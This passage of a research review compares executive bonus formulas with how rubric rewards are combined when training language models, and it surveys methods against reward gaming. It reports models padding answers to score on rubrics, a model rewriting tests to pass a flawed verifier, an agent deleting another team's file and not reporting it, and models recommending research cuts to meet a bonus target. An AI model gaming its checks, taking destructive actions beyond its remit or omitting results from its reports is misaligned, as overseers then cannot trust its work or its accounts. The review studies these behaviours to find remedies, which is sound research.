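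Training the smaller model on the weighted sum raised its coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Two judges from different model families compared answers without seeing any rubric. Excluding ties, one preferred the untrained model in 66% of cases and the other in 94%.

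Mahmoud and colleagues had seen a similar reversal and linked it to what their rubrics left out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that adding up the points also contributes, because each criterion is worth a fixed number of points however hard it is to meet. Judging correctly how urgent a case is may earn as much as reminding the patient to drink fluids. The model can't reliably do the clinical reasoning needed to judge urgency, so it raises its score with easy additions like the one-sentence reminder.

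Grouping changes what each criterion is worth. Suppose a group earns its weight only if all its criteria hold, and that the model meets each criterion $j$ independently with probability $p_j$. The expected gain from a small improvement on criterion $i$ is then proportional to:

$$\prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

where the product runs over the other criteria in the group. Say a group has three equally weighted criteria, which the model meets 90%, 90% and 20% of the time. Under a sum, meeting any of them 10 percentage points more often adds 3.3% of the group's weight to the expected score. Under the all-must-hold rule, the same improvement adds only 1.8% for one of the easy criteria but 8.1% for the hard one.

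The proposed method, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each checklist into two to five groups before training. In medical triage, the groups might cover ruling out emergencies, planning tests, and deciding where the patient should go. The language model rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, which specifies a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that earns a response no credit for that group.

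### Testing the incentive before training

The researchers measured what each reward encourages without training a model. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to mimic those of trained models, and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
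| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer that dropped its key recommendation and mentioned one more item would gain points overall. Grouping the criteria removed the gain from mentioning an extra item, and ProRubric's +2.2 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The needless test lowered the score only with ProRubric, probably because its failure clauses can cover faults that no criterion mentions.

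However, none of the rewards fell much when the key recommendation was missing, possibly because many of the untrained model's answers already failed the relevant group and had no credit there to lose. The grouped rewards therefore seem to work mainly by giving less credit for padding, and much less by penalizing omissions.

### Changing one thing at a time

The next table shows the smaller model's results after training with different rewards, averaged over three runs.

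| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Appropriateness did not recover under the new weights, which tripled the value of critical criteria and removed the value of duplicates and formatting. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but did not restore appropriateness either. A strong enough penalty for moving away from the original model restored it to 49.3, but coverage fell to 28.4, so the model had stopped learning most of what the rubric rewarded.

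Changing the rule worked better. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording raised appropriateness by 8.9 points, about a third of the 28.1 points lost under the weighted sum. Letting the judge read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10 raised it slightly more. Coverage also rose in both cases. Since appropriateness is a held-out measure, its rise is good evidence that the new rules reduced gaming and did not just redirect it. The larger model showed the same pattern. Its appropriateness was 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training on the weighted sum, and 45.8 after training with ProRubric.

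### Limits of the result

Partial credit for each group and a single overall score both did as well as ProRubric's yes-or-no verdicts. The study therefore does not show that strict all-or-nothing rules are best. None of these rewards scores each criterion separately and adds up the results.

All of them also left the model well below its starting point on appropriateness. ProRubric still sums the scores of its groups, so a model can gain by adding material, and the model trained with it wrote answers averaging 9,800 characters. When the two judges compared answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model to the ProRubric model in 33% of decided cases, and the other did in 80%.

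The rubric's content also matters. In another run, the researchers kept the weighted sum and added one heavily weighted criterion, which required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose to 34.2, almost as much as it did with grouping. With ProRubric, the same criterion raised it from 36.8 to 43.1. The new criterion checks much the same things as the physicians' criteria, so these scores are no longer fully independent of the training reward. Even so, Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation and the argument about sums both seem partly right.

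Imitation did better than any of the rewards. The researchers trained another copy of the model to imitate example answers, each the highest-scoring of six on the rubric. This copy scored 66.3 for appropriateness, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. However, imitation worsened performance in other fields. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the larger model lost 12 points after imitation training but gained about 7 after training with either the weighted sum or ProRubric.

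Results also varied by field. The researchers compared fields using four general criteria for appropriateness, such as leaving out unnecessary material. After training on the weighted sum, scores on these criteria fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria or scoring them as a whole recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. The science criteria mostly require real derivations, so answers rarely earn points just for naming a relevant item. Most of the loss in science came from long, unfocused answers. The researchers do not know why writing improved. The science rubrics were also much shorter than the others, so the effect of the field can't be separated from that of the rubric.

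A language model scored all these evaluations. It agreed with physicians almost as much as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it was less reliable on complex answers.

### Multiplying two scores

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) directly compared adding two reward components with multiplying them. A verifier checked whether an answer was correct, and a second model, called a discriminator, estimated how likely the answer was to have come from a set of demonstrations rather than from the model in training. The discriminator kept learning during training, so it could detect new habits in the model's answers as they appeared.

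One of their tasks, Countdown-Code, has a deliberately flawed verifier. The model must combine a few numbers to reach a target and return two files, one with its solution and one with the tests. It should leave the tests alone, but it can pass by rewriting them. With the verifier's score as the only reward, the model cheated in more than 96% of its answers. When Damani and colleagues multiplied that score by the discriminator's, cheating fell to about 1%, and the share of problems the model actually solved rose from 20% to 60%. About 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating, so the method didn't depend on perfect examples.

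Adding the two scores worked much less well on this task. Suppose an answer with rewritten tests gets 1 from the verifier and 0.05 from the discriminator, while an honest attempt gets 0.5 from the discriminator and solves the problem 40% of the time.

| Strategy | Average reward under the sum | Average reward under the product |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the tests | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Attempt the problem honestly | 0.90 | 0.20 |

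Cheating scores higher than honest work if the measures are added, but lower if they are multiplied. Even with multiplication, cheating would score higher if the model could solve only 5% of the problems, because an honest attempt would then average 0.025.

The choice made little difference in the other comparison, which involved fixing errors in Python programs. There the discriminator favored small edits like those human programmers make. A small edit can also pass the tests, so the two scores didn't conflict, and even the sum led to small, correct fixes.

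The additive reward in this comparison gave the two scores equal weight. In the example above, doubling the discriminator's weight would also give honest work a higher reward than cheating (1.40 against 1.10). The experiment therefore shows that multiplying the scores can work without a carefully chosen weight, but it doesn't show that every weighted sum would fail. The product's success also depended on cheating being easy to detect. Damani and colleagues caution that their method will not always prevent reward hacking.

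### When one criterion depends on another

Grouping treats all the criteria in a group alike, but some criteria only make sense if others hold. An answer should get little credit for using evidence well if its facts are wrong, and it shouldn't lose points for omitting a medical disclaimer if it gives no medical advice. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents these dependencies as a graph, where an arrow from one criterion to another means that credit or blame for the second depends on the first.

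Their method first has a judge score each criterion between 0 and 1. It then discounts a criterion's score, $p_i$, according to how well the answer meets each criterion it depends on:

$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \left(q_j + (1 - q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

Here $j$ runs over the criteria that $i$ depends on, and $q_j$ is the adjusted score of criterion $j$. The number $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of its credit that criterion $i$ keeps if criterion $j$ fails completely. Lv and colleagues set it to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that determines whether the criterion applies. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

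Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for its use of evidence, and factual accuracy is a strong prerequisite. If accuracy scores 0.45, the multiplier is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.56, and the evidence score drops to about 0.50. If accuracy scores 0.55, the evidence score drops to about 0.58. A hard gate at 0.5 would give 0 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, even though the difference in accuracy may just be noise in the judge's scores.

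Lv and colleagues trained two models with each rule, tested them on medical, writing and legal questions, and averaged the scores over three runs.

| Rule | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Soft discounts | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The hard gates did worse than the plain sum. The researchers think this is because the gates discard credit an answer deserves whenever the judge is wrong about a prerequisite. In human-labeled cases, the hard gates kept 23% of the deserved credit, while the soft discounts kept 65%. The content of the graph also mattered, since random arrows did slightly worse than no graph. Writing the conditions into the criteria and using a plain sum achieved a little over half of the improvement.

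These scores come from rubrics much like the ones used in training. Higher scores are weak evidence of better answers, because in the ProRubric study such scores also rose while appropriateness fell. In a blind comparison, people preferred answers from models trained with soft discounts to answers from models trained with the sum in 73% of the cases that weren't ties. But they judged how well the answers fit the rubric and did not check the facts as experts would.

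### Transforming scores before adding them

A sum can also behave like a joint rule if the designer transforms each score first. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, applied this to reward models. The researchers compare each answer with a reference answer that is good enough, and use this reward:

$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma\left(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\right)$$

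Here $r_i$ is the answer's score on measure $i$, $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer's score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. In these reward models, $\sigma$ gives the probability that a person would prefer the answer to the reference on that measure. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so if the judgments on different measures are independent for a given answer, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on every measure.

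Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Adding the raw scores gives both answers the same total. But the chance of being good on both measures is 81% for the first answer and about 45% for the second, so the transformed reward is clearly higher for the balanced answer.

The transformation also reduces the reward for improving a score that is already high. Raising a 99% chance to 99.9% makes an answer about ten times as likely after training on the raw score, but only 1% more likely after training on the transformed one. This removes most of the incentive to push a measure to extremes, where its errors tend to be largest. In the experiments, models trained on transformed rewards relied less on two known tricks, writing answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.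 A larger reward model not used in training also rated their answers higher.

The designer still has to choose the reference answers, which affect the reward much as weights do. If the reference is too easy to beat, the reward levels off too early. If it is too hard to beat, the transformation has almost no effect and the reward again behaves like an ordinary sum.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied rubrics in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* and found another reason why equal weights do not give criteria equal influence. A judge separates good answers from bad ones more sharply on some criteria than on others. They expected better rankings when they used the correct labels to remove these differences, but with one judge, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because the correction also magnifies noise, as rescaling can. Turning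 the scores into yes-or-no verdicts was far worse, at 31.4%, because it produces many ties. Limiting how much any one criterion can add to the difference between two answers gave better rankings than the other methods they tried.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, use a statistical model from educational testing to combine the verdicts. The model treats them as evidence about a single underlying quality and gives more influence to criteria that distinguish better answers from worse ones. On hard medical and science criteria, this improved scores by 2.8 to 5.6 points over ordinary GRPO. Because the model assumes that every criterion reflects the same quality, it would suit a rubric for medical accuracy better than one that mixes accuracy with politeness.

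### Limiting some measures while maximizing another

A designer can also set a required level for some measures and let training maximize something else. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-2, an older language model, in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The model had to continue everyday conversations, and its reward combined two measures. One compared the wording of its reply with that of a reference reply, and the other compared their intent, such as asking a question or giving information.

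The researchers used an average of other text-quality scores as their held-out measure. When they trained the model on either reward measure alone, the held-out score rose and then fell. They call the turning point the proxy point, because beyond it the reward measure is no longer a useful proxy for quality. Because the two reward measures were correlated, the best stopping points when they were used together differed from those for each alone.

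They then trained the model to reach the proxy points while staying as close as possible to its original behavior. The method maximizes:

$$v_0 + \sum_i \mu_i\,(v_i - \theta_i)$$

where $v_0$ measures closeness to the original model, $v_i$ is the average score on measure $i$, and $\theta_i$ is its proxy point. The weights $\mu_i$ change during training. If a measure is below its proxy point, its weight rises, and once the measure gets there, the weight falls. In the most successful version, the weight could become negative, which pushed the score back down if it went too far.

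This version achieved a higher held-out score than a fixed weighted sum and remained more stable when training ran three times as long. But setting the targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results. Finding the right targets also required some access to the true objective, or at least to a good held-out measure. This is a serious limitation, because a designer who could easily measure the true objective would have less need for the formula.

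*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a learned reward model. The function that kept the weights within bounds made them adjust too slowly, so the researchers replaced it with simple cut-offs.

Later research has mostly applied constraints to safety. Researchers usually train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximize helpfulness while keeping average harm within a limit. A high helpfulness score can't make up for exceeding the limit, but harmless answers to some questions can still offset harmful answers to others. If the limit is 0.1, a model can meet it by giving 90 harmless answers and 10 that each score 1 for harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several successors to this approach. One of them, HC-RLHF, requires high statistical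 confidence that the model is within the limit, and another, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of harm instead of only its average.

Another problem is that the weights and the model keep adjusting to each other. Moskovitz and colleagues note that the theory guarantees a good result only for the average over training, not for the final model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that averaging a large model's parameters is impractical, and uses a fixed penalty that applies only when expected harm exceeds the limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the adjustable weights but changes how training updates them, so that the final model converges.

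### What joint rules cost

A joint rule can leave a model with too few successes to learn from. If a model meets each of ten criteria 74% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten only about 5% of the time. If it writes eight answers to each question, all eight will fail on about two thirds of the questions, and GRPO learns nothing from those questions.

Similarly, when the ProRubric researchers merged each rubric into a single group, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the answer groups. Coverage was 33.5, compared with 35.0 when rubrics were divided into two to five groups, though appropriateness was no worse.

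Judges' mistakes also remove more credit under a joint rule. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of the criteria that an answer meets, a perfect answer loses about 10% of its points under a sum. If a group of six criteria must all be met to earn any credit, the same answer would lose all the group's credit 47% of the time.

A gate also makes the whole reward depend on one measure. *CARE* (2026) adds criteria against known forms of gaming and sets the reward to zero if an answer violates any of them, which works only if the judge notices the violation. A model that learns to fool the gate gains everything the other measures offer, not just one measure's share. Binding share grants create the same risk for executives.

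Finally, joint rules can create sharp jumps in the reward, like the thresholds in bonus plans. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted sum but sets it to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. If there are two essential criteria, an answer that scores 0.5 on one and 1 on the other keeps its points, while an answer that scores 0.99 on both gets zero.

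The jump can occur in odd places, because their method first rescales each criterion's scores within a group of answers. If every answer does well on a criterion, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. If one answer scores 0.97 on two essential criteria and all the others score 0.99, it would count as only partly meeting both and earn zero. GRPO can make the jump matter even more. If only one of eight answers clears a gate and earns a reward, its advantage is about 2.5, whether it cleared the gate easily or barely.

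## Does hiding or changing the weights help?

Executives usually know the weights in their bonus formula before the year begins, and a model in training is usually scored by the same formula at every step. Both can therefore learn to do whatever earns points most easily. A designer could try to prevent this by keeping the weights secret or by changing them.

The idea of hiding what will be measured dates back at least to 1830, when the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study every subject if they couldn't know which parts the examiners would test. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) gives a modern example, the U.S. News law school rankings. The ranking is a weighted sum with public weights, which in 2013 were 40% for reputation, 25% for selectivity, 20% for graduates' employment and 15% for faculty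 resources. Some schools cut their full-time enrollment to raise their median test scores, or created make-work jobs for their own graduates. In 2010 U.S. News signaled that it would no longer be fully transparent about its method.

### Why a coin toss can balance effort

Suppose a hospital manager has ten days to divide between cutting waiting times and preventing infections. A day spent on waiting times earns 10 points, and a day spent on infections earns 8. If every point pays $500, the manager spends all ten days on waiting times and earns $50,000. If the manager instead divided the days to score about 44 points on each measure, they would earn about $44,000.

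Suppose the board pays $1,000 per point on one of the measures, and tosses a coin at the end of the year to decide which. Spending ten days on waiting times will earn either $100,000 or nothing, while the even split earns $44,000 however the coin lands. The gamble still pays more on average, but a manager who dislikes risk may prefer the certain $44,000.

If the board knew that this manager found infections harder, it could pay 25% more for infection points. In the model of Ederer and colleagues, only the manager knows which task is harder. If the board offered two plans, each paying extra for a different task, managers would pick the plan that pays extra for the task they find easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of weighted sums with known weights can get both kinds of manager to work on both tasks.

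In the full model the agent also chooses how hard to work. A unit of effort on the harder task costs $\lambda$ times as much as one on the easier task. The coin decides which task earns the rate $\beta$, and the other earns $k\beta$. An agent who works on both tasks chooses:

$$e_{\text{easy}} + \lambda\, e_{\text{hard}} = \frac{\beta(1+k)}{1+\lambda}$$

$$e_{\text{easy}} - e_{\text{hard}} = \frac{1}{r\beta(1-k)}\,\ln\frac{\lambda-k}{1-k\lambda}$$

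Here $r$ measures how strongly the agent dislikes risk. The gap between the two efforts shrinks as $r$ rises, or as $k$ falls and the coin toss matters more. The table applies these equations with $\lambda = 1.25$ and $r = 1$, and sets the rates so that the agent's total effort cost is the same in every row. The last column shows how much the company must pay the agent for bearing the risk from measurement error, relative to the payment under the known formula, if the errors in the two measures are independent.

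| Formula | Effort on easier task | Effort on harder task | Cost of measurement luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: rate of 1 for both tasks | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Coin toss: 1.5 for one task, 0.75 for the other | 0.96 | 0.03 | 1.4 |
| Coin toss: 2.25 for one task, nothing for the other | 0.50 | 0.40 | 2.5 |

Mild secrecy achieves almost nothing. If the task the coin doesn't pick earns half pay, the agent still neglects the harder task, so the coin has to affect pay a great deal. In the bottom row, the agent balances the tasks until an extra dollar is worth 25% more when the coin picks the harder task, which just makes up for the extra effort. But the scheme in that row also makes the agent's pay depend heavily on a single noisy measure, and the company has to compensate for this.

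### When secrecy is worth its cost

Ederer and colleagues show that a known formula is better than a hidden one if the board knows which task the agent finds easier, or if the agent finds both equally easy. It is also better if the agent isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the board cares less about balance than the agent cares about avoiding the harder task.

If the board values balance enough, the coin toss wins when the tasks differ only slightly in difficulty, because a little uncertainty is then enough to make the agent balance them. It also wins when the agent strongly dislikes risk and the measures are precise. The last case is when the errors in the two measures are tiny or almost perfectly correlated, because paying for both would then do little to cancel out luck. In the extreme version of each case, the board does as well as if it knew which task was harder.

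These results compare the coin toss only with known weighted sums. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that if the board could use any formula, however complicated, some known formula would always do better than the coin toss. In the hospital example, the board could announce that it pays $1,000 per point on whichever measure has the lower score. The manager would again split the days evenly and earn $44,000, with no coin toss. This is the minimum rule, one of the joint rules already discussed, so secrecy partly substitutes for joint aggregation. Ederer and colleagues defend the coin toss as easier to understand than a complicated formula. They cite an experiment by Abeler and Jäger in which people facing complex incentives chose effort levels further from the ones that paid best.

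The model also covers only one kind of gaming, the neglect of a valuable task. An executive who can easily inflate both measures can do so to guard against the coin toss. Hiding the weights would then spread the manipulation more evenly across the two measures without reducing it.

### Leaving the weights to a supervisor

Boards rarely choose weights at random, but they often let someone choose them after seeing the results. In the model, this works at least as well as the coin toss. A board that wants to save money will base pay on the measure with the lower score, so an agent who neglects one task can expect to be paid on that task.

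Real supervisors may choose differently. In 2003 Christopher Ittner, David Larcker and Marshall Meyer published a study of an international retail bank they called Global Financial Services. The bank based bonuses on a balanced scorecard, a set of financial and non-financial measures, and let supervisors decide how to weight them. According to a summary by the accounting professor James Martin, supervisors ignored some of the measures, considered factors that weren't on the scorecard, and changed their criteria from one period to the next. Employees complained of favoritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard.

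*Performance Measure Congruity* reports that the supervisors gave most of the weight to financial measures. They also gave more weight to measures with explicit targets, but not to the non-financial measures that better predicted financial results. An employee who noticed the emphasis on financial results would have had good reason to concentrate on them, which secrecy is supposed to prevent. The bank's employees were therefore uncertain about their pay without having a clear incentive to balance their work.

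The reported findings come from one bank and concern weights and complaints. They show that discretion can be unpopular enough to end a plan, but not whether employees manipulated their results less while the plan lasted. In *Rethinking Performance Measurement*, Meyer describes a more general dilemma: people game a formula that combines several measures, but if a supervisor combines the measures by judgment, people can't see how their performance affects their pay.

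Evidence on secrecy itself is harder to find. Ederer and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Dranove and others, which found that public report cards on US hospitals and physicians increased gaming, such as avoiding sick patients, and left patients worse off. That supports the view that transparency can be harmful, but publishing results is different from revealing the weights in a pay formula. A 2020 paper by Corgnet, Gächter and Hernán González is titled *Working Too Much for Too Little: Stochastic Rewards Cause Work Addiction*. If random rewards do make people work too much, the model of Ederer and colleagues leaves out a possible harm, but this wouldn't show that people also divide their effort more evenly.

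### Removing criteria at random

AI developers can change a formula thousands of times during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly removed a share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. The reward was the weighted share of the remaining criteria that an answer met. With 30 criteria and a 50% dropout rate, about 15 counted at one step, and a different random selection counted the next time that question came up. The method always kept at least three criteria.

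At each step, all 16 of the model's answers to a question were scored on the same selection of criteria. Otherwise, an answer could beat the rest of its group just by drawing easier criteria. The judge still marked the whole rubric in a single call, so dropout required no extra calls.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded each model's answers to questions from separate benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The stronger judge, which cost about 20 times as much per word, never affected training, so its score serves as a held-out measure.

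Without dropout, the largest medical model's held-out score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers kept rising to 72%. A judge that was too generous by a constant amount could not produce this divergence. The next table shows the average held-out score late in training (steps 400 to 600).

| Field and model size (billions of parameters) | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
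|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

At least one dropout rate beat the standard method in every row, and the largest gain was 7 points, for the 8-billion-parameter model in science. In that setting, dropping half of the criteria also reduced the share of criteria that the training judge accepted but the stronger judge rejected, from 37.3% to 29.5%. The model's score on the full training rubrics hardly changed (94.8% without dropout and 95.7% with it), so the training score alone would have shown little of this improvement.

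Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the 8-billion model's held-out score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half of the criteria dropped. Stopping early would have helped more, since the model trained without dropout peaked at 67.5, about ten points above the late average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to a designer who can't tell when to stop. Yang and colleagues also continued training the 8-billion models for two full passes through the data, and the advantage of dropout persisted.

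The medical results are much less certain than the science results. Nearly every figure comes from a single training run, but the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half of the criteria dropped. One run scored 26.2 and the other 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The 3.1-point difference between the two runs is larger than any gain from dropout in medicine. The 7-point gain in science is more than twice that difference, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

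Dropping too many criteria can also hurt. For the 8-billion-parameter medical model, dropping about 60% of them lowered the late score to 27.7, slightly below the score without dropout. Yang and colleagues suggest that the remaining criteria no longer cover everything that makes an answer good.

### Near-duplicates and adaptive weights

Many rubrics reward the same thing several times. One medical rubric in the study concerns the age at which children tend to get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Four of its criteria reward the anatomical explanation in different ways, and one requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity." If dropout removes each criterion independently with a probability of one half, it removes all four at only one step in 16 on average. At the other steps, at least one still rewards the same content.

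Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or removes each group as a whole, so these four would disappear together about half the time. For the same reason, averaging many measures helps little when they share their errors. Compared with removing criteria independently, block dropout raised the late held-out score by 1.5 to 2.2 points in science and 0.8 to 2.8 points in medicine. But the 2.8 comes from the later pair of runs on the 4-billion-parameter medical model, and in the earlier pair independent dropout scored 1.1 points higher. The science gains are more consistent, appearing at all three model sizes. Removing whole groups also changes the reward more than removing the same number of unrelated criteria, so part of the benefit may come from stronger dropout rather than from the grouping itself.

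Yang and colleagues also tested POW3R, which changes the weights deliberately instead of at random. It gives more weight to criteria that some answers in a group meet and others don't, because those criteria distinguish between the answers. In medicine, POW3R had a late held-out score of 27.0, compared with 28.2 for fixed weights, and did worse at every checkpoint. The training judge also gave more undeserved credit with POW3R.

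This may be because a trick produces exactly this pattern while the model is learning it. Suppose 8 of 16 answers include an empty summary that satisfies a criterion for good organization. The criterion then separates the answers as sharply as possible, so POW3R raises its weight and the trick spreads faster. The extra weight disappears once all the answers include the summary, but by then the model has learned to include one.

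This test used only one run, and the 1.2-point gap is smaller than the difference between the two identical medical runs. Yang and colleagues also did not smooth the weights over time or balance them within categories of criteria, as the original method does. The result is therefore weak evidence against POW3R itself. Like the ProRubric study, where a fixed set of new weights failed to help, it suggests that better weights are hard to find.

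### Whether the two mechanisms are the same

Random weights seem to help in both settings, but probably for different reasons. A risk-averse executive balances effort because an unlucky draw would hurt more than a lucky one would help. In the model of Ederer and colleagues, an executive who cared only about average pay would put all effort into the easier task whether the weights were random or known.

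GRPO has no comparable aversion to risk, and over many steps the good and bad draws largely cancel out. Yang and colleagues show this for an answer's lead over its group, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If $d_k$ is the answer's weighted lead on criterion $k$, $u$ is its total lead on the full rubric, and training drops each criterion with probability $f$, the lead that remains has:

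$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\,u \qquad\qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k d_k^2$$

Suppose one answer is six points ahead of its group on a single criterion, while another is one point ahead on each of six criteria. If training drops a random half of the criteria at each step, both answers keep an average lead of three points. But the first answer's lead is six points at some steps and zero at others, while the second's is usually between two and four. Dropout therefore adds more noise to the reward when an answer's lead comes from one criterion than when it is spread over many, without changing which answer has the larger lead on average.

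Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than an established mechanism, that this noise slows the learning of tricks that satisfy a single criterion. This fits their observation that, late in training, answers without dropout consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, while answers with dropout stayed more varied. However, the standard deviation that GRPO divides by also depends on which criteria remain, and that could shift the average direction of training somewhat.

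Dropout might also just delay the same decline, so the researchers compared models at points where the training judge gave the same share of undeserved credit. In medicine, when that share was 40%, the held-out score was 28.5% without dropout and 31.3% with half of the criteria dropped. In science, at a share of 35%, the scores were 50.8% and 52.5%, respectively. This suggests that dropout somewhat improves the answers as well as slowing the gaming, but the comparison again relies on single runs.

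To reproduce the executive's motive, a designer would have to build risk aversion into the reward. One way would be to score each answer on several random selections of criteria and use the lowest score. An answer that relied on one heavily weighted criterion would then do badly if any selection left that criterion out. Unlike ordinary dropout, this would change which answers earn the most on average.

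## How far does the comparison between executives and models hold?

The case of random weights shows that a finding about executives does not automatically apply to models. It is more likely to apply if trained models behave similarly and if the cause of that behavior in companies is also present in training.

### Costs that arrive later

When an executive cancels research to reach a bonus threshold, this year's score rises but the company is worse off later. AI agents sometimes do something similar. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on safety tests. An agent had to free up space in storage shared by several software teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

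The agent's behavior is closer to the research cut than to profit shifting, because the loss fell on someone else and not on the agent's own later score. The test also can't show whether a training reward taught the agent to do this.

Language models can also recommend cutting or delaying spending to reach an executive's bonus target. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models to advise a fictional company on its spending. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million, and the company was on course either to beat that target by $40,000 or to miss it by $30,000. Canceling a $75,000 research program or postponing an $80,000 marketing campaign would make up the shortfall. The researchers told each model to be objective and consider long-term value, and their instructions differed only in whether the model reported to the chief executive,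 the board or the outside auditors.

Over 5,757 trials, models that reported to the chief executive cut an extra 8.1% of the budget, or about $6,000, when the bonus was at stake. The extra cut was 3.5% for models that reported to the board and 4.3% for those that reported to the auditors. The bonus made no detectable difference when the decision concerned equipment whose cost would not affect operating income. Five of the eight models showed a clear effect under the chief executive, and the other three showed none.

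The gap between the chief executive and the auditors is only marginally significant. A follow-up with four of the models, all reporting to the chief executive, is more convincing. The extra cut was 12.2% when the bonus went to that executive and 4.2% when it went to a colleague.

In another follow-up, So and Imas gave six models an official figure for the future value that the research cut would destroy. The table shows how much more the models cut, as a percentage of the budget, when the bonus was at stake.

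| The model reports to | Main experiment | Future loss stated |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive | +8.1 | +0.9 |
| The auditors | +4.3 | −6.9 |
| Difference | +3.8 | +7.8 |

The difference grew because the models that reported to the auditors became more protective of the research, while those that reported to the chief executive made hardly any more cuts for the sake of the bonus. This weakens So and Imas's interpretation of the larger difference as a sign that the bias survives when the long-term loss is obvious. The researchers also left out one model after seeing its results, and including it reduces the difference to 4.2.

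These experiments show that many models will give up some future value to reach a bonus threshold if the prompt gives them a reason to. They don't show that training on a reward produces this behavior. The bonus also belonged to someone other than the model.

### What the evaluator gets to see

An executive can gain by choosing when to disclose information. A judge model normally reads a whole answer at once, so a model in training gains nothing from delay. It could still gain by choosing where to put information in the answer, or by leaving information out.

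The physicians' criteria in the ProRubric study marked down answers that buried an emergency referral. A model that buries one is probably just padding its answer, because it earns points for the padding and none for hiding the referral.

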